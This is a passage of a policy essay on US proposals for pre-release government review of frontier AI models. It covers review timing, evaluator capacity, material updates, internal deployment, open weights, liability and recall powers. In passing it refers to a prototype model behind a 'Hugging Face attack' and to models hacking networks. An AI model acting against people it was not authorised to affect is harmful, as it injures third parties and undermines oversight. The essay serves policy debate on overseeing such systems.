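Waiting for the finding shortens the time that the developer of the best model spends in the lead only if its competitors don't wait too. Suppose Alder finishes Larch on 1 March, and Hazel, an invented competitor, finishes a better model on 19 April.

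| Rule | Alder releases | Hazel releases | Alder's time in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither waits | 1 March | 19 April | 49 days |
| Both wait 30 days | 31 March | 19 May | 49 days |
| Only Alder waits | 31 March | 19 April | 19 days |
| Alder waits 60 days, Hazel waits 30 | 30 April | 19 May | 19 days |

Making some developers wait longer than others does as much damage as a rule that covers only one company. The American AI Security Act's optional extra 30 days could therefore matter more to developers than the standard 30, especially if they suspect that officials decide on extensions for political reasons. Regulators should publish the grounds for an extension in advance.

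The public would get each model a month later. That delay could be harmful if the model is good at finding treatments or fixing software flaws. But the delay would not grow with each new model, as long as developers could build the next one during the review.

Developers could also shorten the wait by giving evaluators a nearly finished model while training continues. The evaluators would then have to repeat the most important tests on the final version, because late training can make a model much more capable. If the main review took three weeks and the repeat took one, Alder would wait only a week after training ended.

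### How many evaluators it would take

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a pre-release requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. It counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that, with so few, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private evaluators.

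The number of releases has to be a guess. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic produced Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, among others. That is a rate of at least nine a year, but some developers release fewer. The estimate below assumes:

- five developers, each with eight models a year that need a full review
- 30 days for each review
- a team of ten people, who work on one model at a time

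Forty 30-day reviews a year would take 1,200 days in total, so on average 3.3 reviews would be under way at once. Four teams, or 40 people, could do the work if releases were evenly spaced. If releases came at random, four teams would be too few nearly a quarter of the time, and six teams, or 60 people, would be too few only about 5 per cent of the time. Developers probably bunch their releases in response to one another, so even six teams might fall behind.

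Sixty specialists is a manageable number for a government, though not for CAISI at its current size. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The estimate of sixty also leaves out updates and foreign models.

### When the evaluator is late

Under the American AI Security Act, a model can go on sale if the NSA misses its deadline for issuing a finding. This protects developers from indefinite delays, but it also means budget cuts could quietly end the reviews. If the agency had two teams instead of six, many models would reach the deadline without a finding and could legally go on sale.

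A time limit also gives the developer a reason to stall. Alder could take ten days to answer each question until time runs out. The countdown should pause whenever the evaluator is waiting for the developer, as long as the evaluator can't keep pausing it with trivial requests.

If the default were instead that the model waits until the evaluator finishes, Alder would have a strong reason to cooperate. But an official could then block Larch by doing nothing, without having to write down a reason that a court could examine.

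A missed deadline could instead lead to a limited release. Alder could sell Larch to vetted customers, with every safeguard switched on, while the evaluator finished the remaining tests. Full release would follow after another 30 days unless the regulator had issued a written finding against it. That would give both sides a reason to finish the tests. The release of open weights should wait by default, because it can't be limited once anyone can copy them.

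### Which update counts as a new model?

A developer may change a model every few weeks. The July FRONTIER Act covers "substantially modified" models, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists "material modification" among the defined terms in the June draft. The review workload depends heavily on which changes count. If each of the 40 models in the estimate were updated monthly and every update needed a 30-day review, about 39 reviews would be under way at any time.

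An update is material if it could make the old finding false, which depends on what that finding was. The amount of extra training is a poor test, because a small amount can undo a model's safety measures. A new name is a worse test, because the developer chooses it.

Suppose the evaluator found that Larch can break into 9 of 20 networks and that the filter reliably blocks hacking requests. Alder then makes four changes:

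| Change | Could it make the finding false? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A new design for the chat window | No | No review |
| A stricter filter | Hardly | Release at once and notify the evaluator |
| More training on computer code | Yes, Larch may now hack better | Screening test, then a full review if the score rises |
| A tool that lets Larch run for a week | Yes, the budget was part of the test | Screening test with the new tool |

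Developers need to release a stricter filter quickly because customers have only the weaker one until then. For example, a fixed 30-day review would have delayed the classifier that Anthropic trained to block Amazon's technique on Fable 5.

Screening every update would still take a lot of work. If half of the 480 updates a year needed a two-day test by a whole team, the tests would take 480 team-days, or about a year's work for two more teams.

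Small changes can also add up. If an update needed a full review only when it raised the score by more than two networks, Alder could release six updates that each added one, and Larch would go from 9 to 15 without another review. Evaluators should compare each update with the last version that had a full review, not with the previous release.

### Use inside the company

A rule that covers only public release misses some of the riskiest uses, including that of the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined others in asking the Senate to require more examination of models before internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would require this, and Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally.

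The difficulty is deciding when internal deployment begins. External deployment starts on a particular day, but Alder's engineers may have used unfinished versions of Larch for months. Nor can a rule forbid all use before a finding, because someone has to run Larch in order to test it. Legislators could draw the line at what the model can reach:

1. Alder can test Larch straight away on isolated machines, with people watching.
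2. Engineers can use it on the company's real code after it passes a screening test or Alder has strict monitoring in place.
3. Larch can do much of the work of building its successor only after a full review.

The third step would slow development more than a delay to public release would, because the delays add up. If Alder builds a new generation every six months using the previous one, it produces six in three years. If each one had to wait 30 days before Alder could use it, a generation would take up to seven months, and Alder would produce about five. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, since Alder could keep using the older model during the review.

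Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop a more advanced one. At 90 days, Alder would produce as few as four generations in three years. The slowdown is intentional, since Amodei argues that safety work needs time to keep up. The SAFE AI Act would control the pace more directly by allowing CAISI to limit how fast capabilities grow and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim notes that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

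The SAFE AI Act could fail because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the delayed measures would begin in September 2028. At the pace Epoch measured, the lead would change hands about 11 times during that wait. Wiblin thinks AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors as early as the summer of 2027. That may well be too early, but an 18-month wait is hard to defend even on much slower forecasts. The companies already have internal tests and outside evaluators, so Congress could require access for government evaluators within, say, 90 days and allow more time for the formal standards.

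### Weights that anyone can download

Alder can withdraw Larch from its own servers in an afternoon, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, remove the refusals and ignore the filter.

This changes how much doubt is acceptable. Suppose Alder would need 20 days to discover a dangerous capability in a hosted model and withdraw the model, while downloaded copies would stay useful to attackers for two years. If harm grows in proportion to time, releasing a dangerous model's weights would do about 36 times as much harm as hosting it. In the earlier case, wrongly releasing the hosted model and wrongly holding it back do equal harm, so Alder may release it if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be dangerous. For open weights, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. If Larch had a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, Alder could sell hosted access to it but not publish its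 weights.

With open weights, outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission, and small companies can run it without depending on Alder. A delay postpones those benefits without removing them. Alder could offer Larch on its own servers for six months, learn what users get it to do, and then publish the weights if nothing alarming emerged. Meanwhile, defenders could fix the flaws Larch had found.

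Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers "interstate and foreign commerce", and Congress can require a foreign company to wait before selling a model to Americans. But it can't stop that company from publishing the weights abroad. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host the weights until someone has tested them, but criminals would download them anyway, while law-abiding security firms that wanted to prepare would have to wait.

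Testing foreign open models immediately after publication makes more sense than banning their use. Evaluators could download a model themselves and tell banks and software companies within days what attackers can now do with it.

### Release to trusted partners

Staged release makes waiting less harmful. A developer first gives the model to a small group, such as security firms and power companies, which can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Executive Order 14409 uses this approach for developers that volunteer, and GPT-5.6 also went to selected partners first.

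But a rule has to specify whether access for partners counts as deployment. If it does, nobody outside the company and the evaluator can use the model until the finding is ready, so defenders lose their head start. If it doesn't, Alder could avoid the rule by calling 10,000 paying customers "partners". A reasonable compromise would be to limit partner access to perhaps 50 organisations and record who used the model and for what.

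The choice of partners needs rules too. A bank that gets Larch a month before its competitors gains an advantage that may have nothing to do with security. Governments could also give early access to friendly companies. Publishing the selection criteria, and the list of partners after the full release, would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Audits, liability and recall

Regular audits don't delay launches, but they come too late to affect most of them. Under the June draft, verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. With two evenly spaced reports a year, a model released halfway between them would be on sale for about 13 weeks before the next one, nearly twice the median time a leader stays ahead. Continuous monitoring helps only if verifiers can issue warnings between reports and someone has the power to act on them.

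Liability makes a company pay for the harm its product does, so it has the advantage of covering dangers that no evaluator thought to test for. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against other people. If that had been the law in July, Hugging Face might have been entitled to damages from OpenAI without having to prove carelessness, depending on how the final text defines responsibility.

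A developer can't pay for more damage than it is worth, as the earlier example of a $200 billion disaster showed. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. And liability could discourage testing if a bad result became evidence against the company in court. Requiring a finding before release would remove the last problem, since Alder couldn't avoid learning the result.

Congress should be careful not to give developers immunity for passing a test. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, as the way to enforce a developer's other duties. If passing protected Alder from lawsuits, Alder would have even more reason to seek a lenient evaluator and less reason to fix dangers the test missed.

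A power to recall models is essential because some findings will be wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

The bill's coverage is narrow. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies only to systems whose training cost more than $100 million. If a company offers such a system to others, its revenue from the system must also have reached $500 million in the previous year. If each model counts as a separate system, a new flagship wouldn't qualify at launch, because it would have no earnings from the year before. An incident must also happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The Hugging Face attack, which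 preceded the bill by days, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill apparently wouldn't have covered it.

Even a well-written recall power works only once someone notices the problem, and Anthropic and Irregular took about three months to notice one in their own tests. A recall is also more disruptive than a delay because customers are already using the model, as they were with Fable 5.

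The best reason to wait may be practical. Before release, Alder wants something from the regulator, so it has a reason to answer questions and provide a version of Larch that doesn't refuse. After release, each request for access makes work for Alder and brings it no benefit.

### Tests, China and large firms

The Washington Examiner piece defends private verifiers partly by arguing that the necessary tests don't exist yet. This is also a good argument against a general waiting period, because holding Larch back for 30 days achieves little if no test can answer the question in that time. The rule should therefore list the questions that must be answered before release, starting with hacking, and add others as evaluators develop tests for them. The rest would have to be handled by precautionary classification.

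The most influential objection in Washington is competition with China. Amodei shares it to some extent, and argues against a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Schiff says in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that oversight should not weaken America's ability to compete with China.

The objection is fairly weak for public release. A 30-day wait doesn't stop Alder from developing its next model, and the American government could use Larch while the public waited. A later release might slow foreign competitors slightly, since they can train their own models on a released model's answers. But Alder would lose a month of sales abroad, during which customers might choose a Chinese product.

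The objection is much stronger for internal use. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, produce a generation every six months, and lose a month each time because the new model can't help with research during its review. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would disappear after six generations, or about three and a half years. Those who want a longer wait before internal use need either an agreement with China or a good reason to think the lead is less valuable than the extra time. Controls on advanced chips might offset some of the loss, but they don't depend on how Congress treats releases, so they don't fully answer the objection.

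Large companies could also gain from a waiting period. OpenAI can pay ten people to deal with evaluators and survive a month without income from a new model. A start-up that has $60 million left and spends $20 million a month would use a third of its money during a 30-day review. If private evaluators are scarce, large companies might book the best teams a year ahead.

The two-stage filter helps start-ups because most of their models would need only a two-day screening test. A common fund could pay for the full reviews, and the administrator could take models in the order they arrive, whatever the size of the company. The wait would still be a burden for the few small firms with a very capable model. Such a firm could sell to vetted customers during the review, as a large one could, but exempting it completely would be a mistake, because a developer's lack of money doesn't make its model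 less dangerous.
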